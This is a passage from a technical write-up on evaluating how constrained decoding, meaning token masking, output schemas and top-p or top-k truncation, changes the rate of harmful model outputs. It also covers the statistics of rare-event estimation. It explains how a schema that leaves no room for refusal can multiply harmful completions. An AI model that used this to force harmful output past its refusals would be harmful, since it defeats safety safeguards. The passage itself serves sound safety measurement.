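In the two-branch example, CARS would need only one draw that begins with a brace to learn that 99.9% of that branch is invalid. Removing that invalid part, 0.8991 of the total probability, would make about 90% of later draws valid. Real grammars are harder to learn. When CARS generated test inputs for software, it still rejected 70% to 95% of its draws after the first 100. An earlier exact method, which recorded only the failures it had drawn, sometimes still rejected more than 99% after 1,000 draws.

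Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues instead correct masked completions with a Markov chain, a sequence of random changes in which each depends only on the current state:

1. Draw a valid completion x with token masking.
2. Cut x at a random point and use masking to write a new ending, which gives a candidate y.
3. Replace x with y with probability min(1, [p(y) · r(x | y)] / [p(x) · r(y | x)]), where r(y | x) is the probability of proposing y when the chain is at x. Otherwise, keep x.
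4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times and return the final completion.

The acceptance rule uses only a ratio of probabilities, so the unknown P(C) cancels out. The chain converges to exact conditioning as long as it sometimes rewrites the whole completion. In a test with one model on program-writing tasks, a version that rewrites everything at every step had about a fifth of masking's divergence from exact conditioning after ten steps. Each step generates up to a full new completion.

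Ten steps would be too few for the two-branch example. When each step rewrites the whole completion, the chain moves from a harmful completion to a harmless one with probability 0.1 per step, and back with probability 0.001. The harm rate falls from 90% to about 32% after ten steps and 1.4% after fifty, compared with 0.99% under exact conditioning. The decline is slow because the candidates come from masking, which rarely produces the harmless branch.

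AdapTrack uses less computation for each answer. When a branch turns out to be mostly invalid, it recalculates the probability of the earlier tokens and randomly keeps or rejects them based on the result. In the PyTorch example, it would keep "matrix" with a probability of about 0.9% (0.55/60.46). Li and colleagues prove that AdapTrack preserves the model's relative probabilities among the completions it has explored. It needed about 20% more model calls than masking when completing functions from TensorFlow version 1, and about 60% more for version 2.

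Özgü and colleagues train a small model, SHIM, that uses the parser's state and the candidate token to predict the chance that the output will finish validly. They train it on 1,000 free-text completions per grammar. On grammars for a simple formal language, SHIM's divergence from exact conditioning was a fifth to a quarter of masking's, and it took at most 1.25 times as long.

SHIM might do worse on refusals. In the earlier 5,000-fold example, where P(C) was 0.0002, 1,000 free-text completions would have only an 18% chance of including at least one valid answer to learn from. The parser's state also doesn't encode meaning, so SHIM may be unable to distinguish a harmful answer from a harmless one.

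Under any of these methods, the harm rate can be inaccurate even when the divergence is low. Suppose harm has a probability of one in a million under exact conditioning and one in a thousand under a corrected decoder, and the relative probabilities of everything else are the same under both. The divergence, as Özgü and colleagues measure it, is only about 0.001. That equals the best result they report for any grammar, even though the decoder's harm rate is a thousand times too high.

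Diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a text at once instead of writing from left to right, have a similar problem. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) gives a method that samples exactly from the valid texts at each round of filling in, for constraints that can be checked with a fixed number of states. Exact conditioning of the model's final output remains intractable, so the harm rate can still differ from the rate under exact conditioning.

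### Which distribution to measure

An evaluator should measure harm under the distribution that the deployed decoder produces. This is the masked distribution for a service that masks tokens, and the exact conditional distribution for a program that filters and retries without limit. If the system writes a draft first, the evaluator should let it write a new draft for every sample.

Real programs usually limit the number of retries, which lowers the harm rate per request. In the two-branch example, three attempts produce a valid answer 25% of the time. About 0.25% of requests then end in a harmful answer, although 0.99% of the answers that pass the filter are still harmful. A report should state which rate it gives.

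The order of sampling steps also matters. If the software drops the least likely tokens before masking, it may remove the harmful continuation after the brace, which has a probability of only 0.001, and leave no valid token. If it masks first, the harmful continuation's probability rises to 1, so the software keeps it. An evaluator who tests an open-weight model should therefore copy the order of operations as well as the schema and temperature.

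The evaluator should also report the harm rate under exact conditioning. Dividing the harm rate under token masking by this rate separates the effect of masking from the effect of the schema. In the two-branch example, the schema raises the harm rate by a factor of 11 and masking raises it by a further factor of about 91, which gives the total factor of 1,000. Sampling by exact conditioning would remove the factor of 91, but removing the factor of 11 would require a different schema, such as one with an "error" field for refusals.

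## Defining the measurement and starting with plain sampling

A harm rate describes a whole system, of which the model is only one part. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), a study of structured output from small models, treats measured behaviour as a joint property of the model, prompt, decoding algorithm, schema and validation step. Before the first run, an evaluator should write down the following settings, and then change nothing but the constraint between the two conditions:

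- the exact prompt, including the system prompt and any format instructions that the provider adds
- the model version and the software that runs it
- the temperature
- any top-k or top-p truncation, which removes unlikely next tokens
- the constraint that the decoder enforces, and whether it masks before or after truncating
- the length cap, and how to count answers that it cuts off
- the judge, and the score at which an answer counts as harmful.

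Small changes to these settings can determine whether sampling finds any harmful answers. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) sampled one model on one prompt and saw no harmful answers at temperature 0.7 but four at 1.0. Length caps can mislead too. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) traced an impossibly low accuracy of 27.2% for a Qwen model to a limit that had cut off the model's reasoning. A cap that cuts answers off before their harmful part would similarly make a model look safer.

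Settings that seem to affect only speed can matter too. *SafeStart* (2026) examines saving computation by activating fewer of a model's specialised sub-networks, and describes the resulting loss of safety as overlooked. Results also vary when the settings stay the same, because batched GPU calculations are not exactly reproducible. When the same study reran seven unmodified models with the prompts in shuffled order, the share of harmful responses moved by up to 2.75 percentage points. An evaluator can alternate between the two conditions during a run so any drift affects both.

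### Truncation is also a constraint

Top-k truncation keeps the k most likely next tokens. Top-p truncation keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold, such as 0.95. Both set the probability of every other token to zero and rescale the rest, as token masking does. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) defines top-k, top-p and grammar constraints side by side in this form. A grammar determines the allowed tokens by a fixed rule, whereas truncation uses the model's own probabilities.

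Truncation can remove some rare completions and make others more likely. If every harmful answer opens with a token of probability 0.001, and more likely tokens already cover 95% of the probability, a top-p threshold of 0.95 makes the probability of harm exactly zero. When truncation keeps a token at this threshold, that token becomes up to 1/0.95 times as likely. These increases multiply along a completion, so a harmful text of 100 tokens that are all kept could become up to 169 times as likely.

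Both effects appear in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* by Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), who calculated how likely a model was to reproduce emails from its training data. When the model could choose only from the two most likely tokens at each step, about 1.5% of the emails had at least a 10% chance of appearing in a single draw, a larger share than with 40 or 80 tokens allowed. Over many draws the order reversed, because the wider settings could still produce emails that the two-token limit ruled out.

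Widely used programs differ in whether they truncate or mask first. vLLM, which serves open-weight models, applies its list of allowed tokens before temperature and truncation. AWS says standard vLLM applies the grammar mask even earlier, before the sampler starts. According to the code in Debian's *sampling.cpp*, llama.cpp normally draws a token without the grammar and keeps it if the grammar allows it. Otherwise, it applies the grammar and draws again. Without truncation, this procedure gives the same probabilities as ordinary masking.

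With truncation it does not. Suppose the first token is "I" with probability 0.90, an opening brace with 0.06 or an opening square bracket with 0.04. The schema forbids "I", only answers that open with the square bracket are harmful, and the top-p threshold is 0.95. (These numbers are invented.)

| Order of steps | Probability of harm |
|---|---|
| No constraint, truncation only | 0 |
| Truncate, then mask | 0 |
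| Draw freely, then redraw with the mask first if invalid | 0.375 |
| Mask, then truncate | 0.4 |

In free text, truncation keeps "I" and the brace, which have a combined probability of 0.96, and drops the bracket. Under the constraint, masking removes "I" before truncation, so the bracket's probability rises to 0.4 and truncation keeps it. The amplification factor has no finite value, because the constrained rate is 0.4 and the free-text rate is zero. An evaluator who finds this should also measure free text without truncation, where the probability of harm is 0.04 and the factor is 10.

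### One definition of harm for both formats

The judge has to label the same content the same way in prose and in the required format. Otherwise the amplification factor partly measures how the judge responds to the format. The instructions for the StrongREJECT judge that Angell and colleagues used are suitable in this respect because they allow unusual formatting if the information is fully present.

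A judge that looks for refusal phrases is unsuitable because it can count harmless answers as harmful. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sampled 100 free-text answers from Llama 2-7B-Chat to each of 50 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. Every request produced at least one "harmful" answer when the judge counted any answer without a listed refusal phrase. Only half did when a language model judged how specific and convincing the answers were. The gap would probably widen under a schema, because a JSON object with an empty list of steps contains no refusal phrase and would be counted as harmful.

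Converting both kinds of answer to a common form before judging makes them easier to compare. A program can copy the field names and values into plain text and replace a bare letter with the option it stands for. The evaluator can then rewrite some prose answers to fit the schema, without changing their content, and check that the labels stay the same.

People should also label a sample from each format separately, since a judge can be reliable overall but unreliable on one format. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) reports a similar check across languages. Agreement between judge and human on unsafe answers, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), was 0.92 for English, 0.82 for Chinese and 0.81 for text that mixed the two.

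### Five quantities to report

Let n be the number of free-text draws and m the number of draws from the masking decoder. Among the free-text draws, h are harmful, c satisfy the constraint, and b are harmful and satisfy the constraint. Among the masked draws, k are harmful. The last column gives the true values for the earlier two-branch example, where a schema accepted either a list of steps or the word "null".

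| Quantity | Meaning | Estimate | Two-branch example |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(H) | Harm in free text | h/n | 0.0009 |
| P(C) | Valid answers in free text | c/n | 0.0909 |
| P(H and C) | Answers in free text that are both harmful and valid | b/n | 0.0009 |
| P(H \| C) | Harm under exact conditioning | b/c | 0.0099 |
| q(H) | Harm under token masking | k/m | 0.9 |

The amplification factor is P(H | C)/P(H) for a program that filters and retries without limit, and q(H)/P(H) for a service that masks tokens. The ratio q(H)/P(H | C) is the part due to masking. The ratio P(H and C)/P(H) is the share of harmful free-text answers that already fit the format. This share is 1 in the example, so the schema removes none of them.

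All five quantities should come from the same prompt. If that prompt asks for the format, the ratios exclude the effect of the request, and measuring that effect takes another free-text run without the format instructions. *Inference for Reasoning Models* separated the effects of requesting and enforcing a format on accuracy. Requesting JSON changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 percentage points across three models, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama-3.1-8B. For refusals, the request may matter more than the enforcement, as Epifantsev and colleagues found when they asked models to reply with a single letter.

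### Drawing and counting

Plain sampling means drawing completions from the system under test and counting the harmful ones. For one prompt, the procedure is:

1. Choose n and m in advance.
2. Draw n completions without the constraint, using fresh randomness for each.
3. Run the format check and the judge separately on every completion, and count h, c and b.
4. Draw m completions from the deployed decoder with the constraint on.
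5. Judge these completions and count k. Keep answers that the length cap cut off in the total m.
6. Calculate the five estimates, with an interval for each.

The free-text run provides four of the five quantities. Its valid answers follow the exact conditional distribution given C, so b/c estimates P(H | C), but it uses only c of the n draws. If P(C) is 0.0002, as in the earlier 5,000-fold example, 10,000 free-text draws yield about two valid answers, far too few for a reliable estimate.

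*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) proves that every masked completion that reaches the end token satisfies the grammar. If an answer in the masked run fails the format check, the cause is therefore probably the length cap or a faulty implementation.

The draws must also be independent. A fixed random seed or a cache that returns stored answers could make all 10,000 draws copies of the first. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) confirmed, before analysing failures, that each combination of model, prompt and temperature had 100 distinct samples. Under a forced choice, many independent draws will have identical text, so the evaluator should check the seeds and request records instead.

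Token probabilities are worth saving along with the text, but their meaning depends on the software. By default, vLLM records "raw" log probabilities at the start of its sampler, before temperature and truncation. If the grammar mask is applied before that point, as AWS describes, these values include the mask and the valid mass is lost. Recovering it requires running the model again without the grammar.

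### When no draw is harmful

Finding no harmful answers in n draws does not mean that the probability of harm is zero. If the true probability is p, each draw is harmless with probability 1 − p, so all n are harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), or about −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

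p ≈ 3/n

If none of n independently sampled completions is harmful, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of harm is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 draws with no harmful completions, the limit is about three in 10,000. Showing that harm is rarer than one in a million takes about three million such draws.

This limit is one-sided, so the whole 5% chance of error lies above it. A two-sided 95% interval puts 2.5% at each end, and *Scoring What Matters* (2026) gives its upper limit as 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. Two common methods fail in this case, according to the study. The bootstrap, which resamples the existing draws, and Student's t interval both give a range from zero to zero, which wrongly implies that harm is impossible.

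Small samples leave the rate of harmful answers very uncertain. With a budget of 1,000 generated tokens, Nazeri and colleagues found no harmful answers from Phi-4 on one prompt, and most of their upper limits on the rate were 0.264. By the formula above, that limit corresponds to about 12 answers. A system that gave harmful answers a quarter of the time could still produce none in a sample that small.

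### How many draws a precise estimate needs

Each draw is either harmful or not, so the estimate h/n has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error, which for small p is

√((1 − p)/(pn)) ≈ 1/√(pn)

The product pn is the expected number of harmful draws. Setting the relative error to 10% gives 1/√(pn) = 0.1, so pn = 100 and

n ≈ 100/p

If one in a million completions is harmful, it takes 100 million draws to get about 100 harmful ones. At 200 tokens per completion, the model must generate 20 billion tokens for one prompt, and the judge must read all of them. The estimate would still have a 95% interval of roughly plus or minus 20%.

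| True probability of harm | Draws for a relative error of 10% | Clean draws needed to put the 95% upper limit at this probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 300 |
| 0.001 | 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 0.0001 | 1 million | 30,000 |
| 0.000001 | 100 million | 3 million |

Accepting a larger relative error greatly reduces the number of draws needed, which is inversely proportional to the square of that error. A relative error of 50% needs only about 4/p draws, or four million when p is one in a million. This may be precise enough to tell a tenfold amplification from a thousandfold one. Ruling out a harm rate above a given level takes even fewer draws (last column), but works only if the true rate is well below that level. If the true rate equals that level, the run has a 95% chance of including at least one harmful answer.

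### The Clopper–Pearson interval

If ten of 10,000 answers are harmful, the estimated probability of a harmful answer is 0.001. The Clopper–Pearson interval gives the range of true probabilities that fit this count. Its lower limit is the probability at which ten or more harmful answers would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the probability at which ten or fewer would occur that often.

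Software can find both limits from the beta distribution, using the formulas in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026). For x harmful draws out of n:

lower limit = the 2.5% point of Beta(x, n − x + 1)

upper limit = the 97.5% point of Beta(x + 1, n − x)

With x = 10 and n = 10,000, these are Beta(10, 9,991) and Beta(11, 9,990), and the interval runs from 0.00048 to 0.0018. The true rate could be anywhere from about half the estimate to nearly twice it. Angell and colleagues give the same case in a footnote but misprint the upper limit as 0.00018, which is below the lower limit.

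The uncertainty in the free-text rate carries over to the amplification factor. If half of all constrained answers are harmful, the estimated factor is 0.5/0.001 = 500. Even if the constrained rate were known exactly, the true factor could lie anywhere from about 270 to 1,040. More constrained draws would not narrow this range, because all of the uncertainty comes from having only ten harmful answers in free text.

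The familiar alternative, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly for rare events. With one harmful answer in 10,000, its lower limit is about −0.0001, which is impossible for a probability. The Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.0000025 to 0.00056. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) notes that the Clopper–Pearson interval contains the true value at least as often as its stated confidence level, but is often wider than necessary.

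That guarantee assumes the sample size was chosen in advance. An evaluator who samples until the first harmful answer appears cannot use the interval unchanged. *Scoring What Matters* treats fixed-budget intervals separately from confidence sequences, which must meet the stricter requirement of being valid at any stopping time. The interval also accounts only for sampling randomness, not for mistakes by the judge.

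### Ten thousand draws per request

Angell and colleagues used plain sampling on a large scale in free text, sampling answers to each request repeatedly. Their main result is the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer, for example 74.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. This share does not measure how often each request leads to harm, because a request that produced one harmful answer counts the same as one that produced 5,000.

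Which model looked safer depended on the number of draws per request. With few draws, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 draws it gave harmful answers to more.

If a request has probability p of producing a harmful answer, the chance of seeing at least one in n draws is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A request with a harm probability of one in 100 will almost certainly produce a harmful answer within 1,000 draws. At one in 10,000, the chance is about 10% after 1,000 draws and 63% after 10,000. Qwen2.5-7B therefore probably had more requests with moderate probabilities of harm, and Llama-3.1-8B more with small ones. Which model is safer on this measure depends on how often users send each request.

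About a quarter of the requests to Llama-3.1-8B produced no harmful answer in 10,000 draws, but the two-sided upper limit on the harm rate for each of them is still 0.00037, or 370 harmful answers per million. Across the five models, the team drew 15.65 million answers. Even if all of those draws had gone to one request and one model, the team could have measured the harm rate to within 10% only if that rate was at least about six in a million. Because repeated sampling takes so many draws, the team turned to importance sampling, which needed far fewer.

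### When plain sampling is enough

The number of draws depends on the probability in the condition under test, so the two conditions can have very different costs. In the 5,000-fold example, harm has a probability of 0.0001 in free text and 0.5 under the constraint. A relative error of 10% takes about a million draws in free text and only 100 under the constraint. (The conditional rate P(H | C) is also 0.5, but collecting 100 valid answers by filtering would take about 500,000 free-text draws.)

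Plain sampling is often sufficient to estimate q(H) if the constraint has made harmful completions common. It is not sufficient when the schema gives the model a good way to refuse, because harmful completions may be as rare under the constraint as in free text.

Some free-text rates are also high enough to estimate by counting harmful answers. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) sampled answers at temperature 2.0 to prompts that models had answered harmlessly under greedy decoding. Between 0.72% and 1.40% of the sampled answers were harmful, depending on the model. Estimating rates of that size on a single prompt with a relative standard error of 10% would take roughly 7,000 to 14,000 samples.

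A pilot of 1,000 draws in each condition is usually enough to decide whether plain sampling is practical. If at least ten draws are harmful, the true rate is probably above 0.48%, and about 21,000 new draws will be enough to estimate it with a 10% relative error. If none are harmful, the rate is probably below 0.37%, and plain sampling is practical only for a modest claim, such as showing that harm is rarer than one in 1,000.

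Plain sampling can also show that a constraint greatly amplifies harm without measuring the free-text rate. Suppose that none of 10,000 free-text answers are harmful and 5,000 of 10,000 constrained answers are. The upper limit on the free-text rate is 0.00037 and the lower limit on the constrained rate is 0.49. The amplification factor is therefore at least about 1,300, but it could be as high as a million or more. Narrowing this range usually requires another estimator for the free-text rate.

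## Estimating harm from constrained samples

The fraction of harmful answers among draws from a constrained decoder directly estimates q(H). An evaluator can also use these draws to estimate P(C), P(H and C) and P(H | C) for the same model in free text, provided the software saves how much probability the decoder removes at each step. The decoder already has to calculate these figures. The resulting estimates are often far more precise than those from the same number of free-text draws.

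### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates a probability under one distribution by drawing from another, the proposal, and reweighting each draw. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.001 in free text, and another decoder produces it half the time. Each appearance then gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. In 1,000 draws from the other decoder, the answer appears about 500 times, so its weights add up to about 1. Dividing by 1,000 gives about 0.001, the free-text probability.

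The same works for any set of completions A. If r(x) is the probability of x under the proposal, then

P(A) = Σ p(x) = Σ r(x) · [p(x)/r(x)], with both sums over the completions in A

The last expression is an average over draws from the proposal, where a draw counts as p(x)/r(x) if it belongs to A and as zero otherwise. Averaging these values over a finite number of draws therefore gives an unbiased estimate, meaning that estimates from many runs would average out to P(A). A single run can still be far off if a few draws have very large weights. Angell and colleagues, who use importance sampling with proposals designed to make harmful outputs more likely, note that the error depends only on the variance.

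The support condition requires that the proposal be able to produce every completion in A that has a positive probability in free text. If the proposal can never produce some of them, their probability is missing from the estimate. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025) calls this a "false zero" and points out that more samples cannot fix it.

### The constrained decoder as the proposal

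In *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, Boyd, Showalter and colleagues (2022) suggested using the masked model itself as the proposal distribution for estimating probabilities such as the chance that a phone user opens one app before another. This distribution is the same as the one produced by token masking, though they use a different name for it.

The weight of a masked draw is easy to calculate. Masking divides p(x) by the product of the valid masses, so dividing p(x) by q(x) gives that product back:

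W(x) = p(x)/q(x) = Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ

*Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Loula, LeBrun et al., 2025) derives the same weight for grammars and notes that the decoder already computes it while sampling. A low weight means the decoder forced the model away from what it would otherwise have written.

Boyd and colleagues needed only the average weight because every masked draw belonged to the set they were studying. Estimating harm also requires a label for each draw. *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) states that the weighted average of any function of the text is an unbiased estimate of a constant times the function's average under exact conditioning. For a hard constraint, the constant is P(C). If the function is a judge's harm label, the product is P(H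 | C) · P(C), which equals P(H and C). None of the three papers applies this result to harm, but doing so is straightforward.

### Four numbers from one set of draws

The procedure for one prompt is:

1. Draw m completions from the masking decoder, and save the valid mass at every step.
2. Multiply the valid masses along each completion to get its weight W. If an answer did not finish, set W to zero.
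3. Judge every completion, and set y to 1 if it is harmful and 0 if it is not.
4. Average y, W and W · y over all m draws, and divide the last average by the one before it.

In the earlier two-branch example, masking produces the harmful branch 90% of the time, with a weight of 0.001, and the harmless branch 10% of the time, with a weight of 0.9. A typical run of 1,000 draws would give the following results.

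| Calculation | Quantity it estimates | In 1,000 draws | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of y | q(H) | 900/1,000 | 0.9 |
| Mean of W | P(C) | (900 × 0.001 + 100 × 0.9)/1,000 | 0.0909 |
| Mean of W · y | P(H and C) | (900 × 0.001)/1,000 | 0.0009 |
| Mean of W · y divided by mean of W | P(H \| C) | 0.0009/0.0909 | 0.0099 |

All four match the true values. The means are unbiased. The ratio has a small bias that shrinks as m grows.

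The relative standard errors in this run are about 1% for q(H) and P(H and C), 9% for P(C) and 10% for P(H | C). Plain sampling would need about ten million free-text draws to estimate P(H and C) as precisely, because fewer than one free-text answer in 1,000 is harmful. It would need about 100,000 draws to match the error on P(H | C). Real weights vary more than the ones in this run, so the reduction in draws will usually be smaller.

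With this proposal, importance sampling never needs more draws than plain sampling to estimate P(H and C) or P(C) to a given precision. The weight W is a product of valid masses, so it cannot exceed 1, and W² is never larger than W. The variance of W · y is therefore at most P(H and C) · (1 − P(H and C)), which is the variance of a plain draw. Other proposals can have weights above 1, so they may need more draws than plain sampling.

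The limit on W also helps when none of the m masked draws is harmful. The rule of three then gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/m on q(H), and the same limit applies to P(H and C) because it cannot exceed q(H).

Estimating P(C) this way is useful even when harm is not the concern, because every finished draw in a masked run contributes to the estimate. When Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues found 2 valid answers among 500 plain draws, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for P(C) ran from about 0.05% to 1.4%, a nearly thirtyfold range.

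A small grammar from Özgü and colleagues is a convenient test of the code. It accepts 00000 and every five-digit binary string that starts with 1, and the model picks each digit at random. Masking produces 00000 half the time, with a weight of 1/16, and every other valid string has a weight of 1. The mean weight should be near 17/32, and the weighted share of 00000 should be near 1/17.

### Effective sample size

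Weighted draws are not all equally informative. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted draws that would be about as informative as the weighted draws in hand:

effective sample size = (ΣW)² / Σ(W²)

The effective sample size equals the number of draws, m, when all the weights are the same and falls to 1 when one draw has all the weight. In the two-branch run it is 90.9²/81.0, or about 102 out of 1,000, because the 100 harmless draws have 99% of the weight.

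This number depends only on the weights, so it can overstate or understate the precision of the harm estimate. Here it understates it. 102 draws from exact conditioning would contain about one harmful answer, too few for a precise estimate, but the weighted run estimates P(H | C) to within 10%.

A run that misses a branch is more dangerous. If an evaluator takes only 20 masked draws, all of them have a 12% chance of beginning with a brace. Every weight is then 0.001, and the effective sample size is 20, the maximum for 20 draws. The estimate of P(C) is 0.001, about a ninetieth of the true value, and the estimate of P(H | C) is 1 instead of 0.0099. Repeating the run with more draws is a better check than the effective sample size, although it can also miss a branch that masked sampling almost never reaches.

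### Harm outside the constraint

Masked draws always satisfy the constraint (apart from those that do not finish), so they never show harmful answers in any other form. The support condition fails for those answers. P(H and C) is therefore only a lower bound on P(H), and it gives an upper bound on the amplification factor:

q(H)/P(H) ≤ q(H)/P(H and C)

The right-hand side equals one divided by the average weight of the harmful draws. In the two-branch example, this is 1/0.001 = 1,000, which matches the true factor because all of the harm fits the schema. If some of the answers the schema forbids were harmful instead of refusals, with a total probability of 0.0081, P(H) would be 0.009 and the true factor would be 100. The masked draws and their weights would not change, so the right-hand side would still be 1,000.

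For exact conditioning, the bound is P(H | C)/P(H and C), which simplifies to 1/P(C). Masked draws can be used to estimate this bound but not to tighten it.

A modest free-text run can remove much of the uncertainty about P(H). If 10,000 free-text draws contain no harmful answer outside the constraint, the 95% upper limit on the probability of such an answer is 0.0003. Adding the 0.0009 from the masked draws puts P(H) between 0.0009 and 0.0012, and the amplification factor between 750 and 1,000. The free-text draws alone would contain about nine harmful answers, which would put the factor between about 530 and 2,200. Combining the two samples works less well when harmful answers are rare and mostly in prose, because the masked draws then miss most of the probability of harm.

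### What the software has to record

The weights are correct only if W really is the ratio between the two distributions under comparison. Several ordinary settings can break this.

If the software saved only masked probabilities, the evaluator can rerun the model without the grammar to get p(x), then divide it by the saved q(x). The rerun must use the original token IDs, because retokenizing the text may produce a different sequence with a different probability. If a commercial service returns no token probabilities, the evaluator can estimate only q(H).

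**Temperature.** The valid masses must come from the probabilities after the temperature adjustment. In the earlier example of two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 10%, a temperature of 0.5 lowers the less likely token's probability to about 1.2%. If that is the only allowed token, recording 10% would make the weight about eight times too large, and errors from successive steps multiply.

When top-k or top-p sampling truncates the distribution, W is no longer the product of the valid masses. To compute it, the evaluator divides each token's final probability in free text by its final probability under the constraint, then multiplies these ratios. Truncating after the mask can also remove valid tokens that could appear in free text, which creates false zeros.

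A dead end is a partial answer that the decoder cannot turn into a valid one. If the software discards such draws and starts again without reporting it, the remaining draws no longer follow q. Discarding a fifth of the draws makes the estimates of P(C) and P(H and C) 25% too high. The ratio P(H | C) is unaffected because both of its parts are too high by the same factor. It is best to turn off automatic restarts and keep dead ends in the total with a weight of zero.

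An answer cut off by a length cap needs the same treatment with and without the constraint. *GrammarRL* (2026), which applies importance weights to grammar-constrained text, allows the end token only when the grammar accepts the text so far, and stops generation at 128 tokens. Under rules like these, some draws reach the cap before they form a valid output. They contribute nothing to P(C) or P(H and C), but a harmful fragment still counts towards q(H) if users would see it.

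### Boyd and colleagues' experiments

Boyd and colleagues tested the masked proposal on four small sequence models, each trained on a different kind of data: product reviews by category, app use, actions in online courses, and Shakespeare's text, character by character. For 1,000 starting points per dataset, they estimated the probability that a given event would first occur K steps ahead, with K from 3 to 11. They gave every method the same number of model calls. To check the estimates, they calculated the true probability exactly up to K = 4 and approximated it with very long importance-sampling runs for larger K.

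Plain sampling consistently gave an estimate of zero at these budgets, an error of 100%. Importance sampling was much more accurate, and using ten times as much computation reduced its error by a factor of about three, as expected for an average of independent draws.

The team also compared it with beam search, which keeps only the most promising partial sequences at each step. Adding up the exact probabilities of the sequences beam search finds gives a lower bound on the answer. This bound has no sampling error, but on three of the four datasets it quickly became poor as K grew, because the probability was spread over too many sequences.

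The paper's hybrid method first uses beam search to collect some likely sequences and adds up their probabilities. It then removes those sequences from the masked proposal, rescales what is left, and uses importance sampling to estimate the remainder. The hybrid had the lowest median error on all four datasets, although the paper notes that it can increase the variance. To estimate harm this way, an evaluator would judge each sequence from the beam search and add only the probabilities of the harmful ones. This would help most with short answers, since a few long texts rarely account for much of the total probability.

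The team ran a smaller set of tests, without the hybrid, on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Importance sampling had a median error of 13% at K = 4, compared with 82% for beam search. The team separately estimated when a sentence, such as one starting "In my opinion", would end, looking up to 30 tokens ahead. Importance sampling had a sixth of the variance of plain sampling for the same computation. *On the Efficient Marginalization of Probabilistic Sequence Models* (Boyd, 2024) repeats this result and extends the approach to events in continuous time.

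This sixfold saving is far smaller than the ten-thousandfold saving for P(H and C) in the two-branch example. The end of a sentence is a fairly common event, so plain sampling estimates it reasonably well. The saving is large when the event is rare in free text but common under masking, and the samples that contain it have similar weights.

Boyd and colleagues also report errors below 25% for events 100 steps ahead, using 10,000 samples. Those queries restricted only the final step, so each weight contained only one valid mass. The results are therefore weak evidence about errors for a JSON answer, where the grammar forbids some tokens at hundreds of steps.

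### Why weights degenerate over long outputs

Each constrained step multiplies a draw's weight by that step's valid mass, so small differences between draws build up. Suppose the valid mass at each step is equally likely to be 1 or 0.8, independently of the other steps. After 200 steps, 1,000 draws have an effective sample size of about 86. After 1,000 steps, a few draws hold nearly all the weight.

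Loula and colleagues cite a general result that the number of draws needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the KL divergence between the exact conditional distribution and the proposal. In the two-branch example, the divergence is about 2.2 and e^2.2 is about 9, so a few dozen draws usually cover both branches. A divergence of 20 would require roughly 500 million draws.

Real constraints can fall anywhere in this range. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) measured the total variation distance between masking and exact conditioning for Qwen3-8B. This is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions give to any set of completions, so q(H) and P(H | C) can differ by at most this much. The distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68 for JSON formats with 3 to 24 valid answers. For strings of balanced brackets, where P(C)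 was about one in ten million, it reached 0.996. At that distance, masking almost never produces the strings that make up most of the exact conditional distribution, and reweighting cannot recover strings that are not in the sample.

Nie and colleagues avoided sampling error for formats with up to 2,000 valid strings by calculating the correction exactly. An evaluator can do much the same for a forced choice or a schema made of short lists by calculating p(x) and q(x) for every valid answer, judging each answer, and adding up the results. The exact correction is intractable for grammars in general, so the evaluator still has to sample in those cases.

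### Sequential Monte Carlo

Ordinary importance sampling applies the weights only after the answers are complete, and by then it may have spent most of its computation on draws that hardly count. Sequential Monte Carlo uses the weights during generation. It works on a group of N partial answers, called particles, which all start empty with a weight of 1:

1. Add one token to each unfinished particle, using token masking.
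2. Multiply the particle's weight by the valid mass of that step.
3. If the effective sample size has fallen below a threshold, such as N/3, resample: draw N particles at random from the group, with replacement and in proportion to their weights, and give each one the average weight.
4. Repeat until every particle has finished.

Resampling tends to drop particles with low weights and duplicate those with high weights. Without resampling, the procedure is ordinary importance sampling. The mean of the final weights is still an unbiased estimate of P(C), and the mean of each final weight times its harm label is an unbiased estimate of P(H and C).

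Lew and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a rule that no word may have more than five letters. Starting from "The Fed says", masking produced "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" and got stuck, because finishing "mortgage" would break the rule. The valid mass collapses at that point, so resampling would probably drop the particle and continue from better ones. Their version of the algorithm also extends several copies of each particle and then selects N distinct ones, which keeps the group from filling with duplicates.

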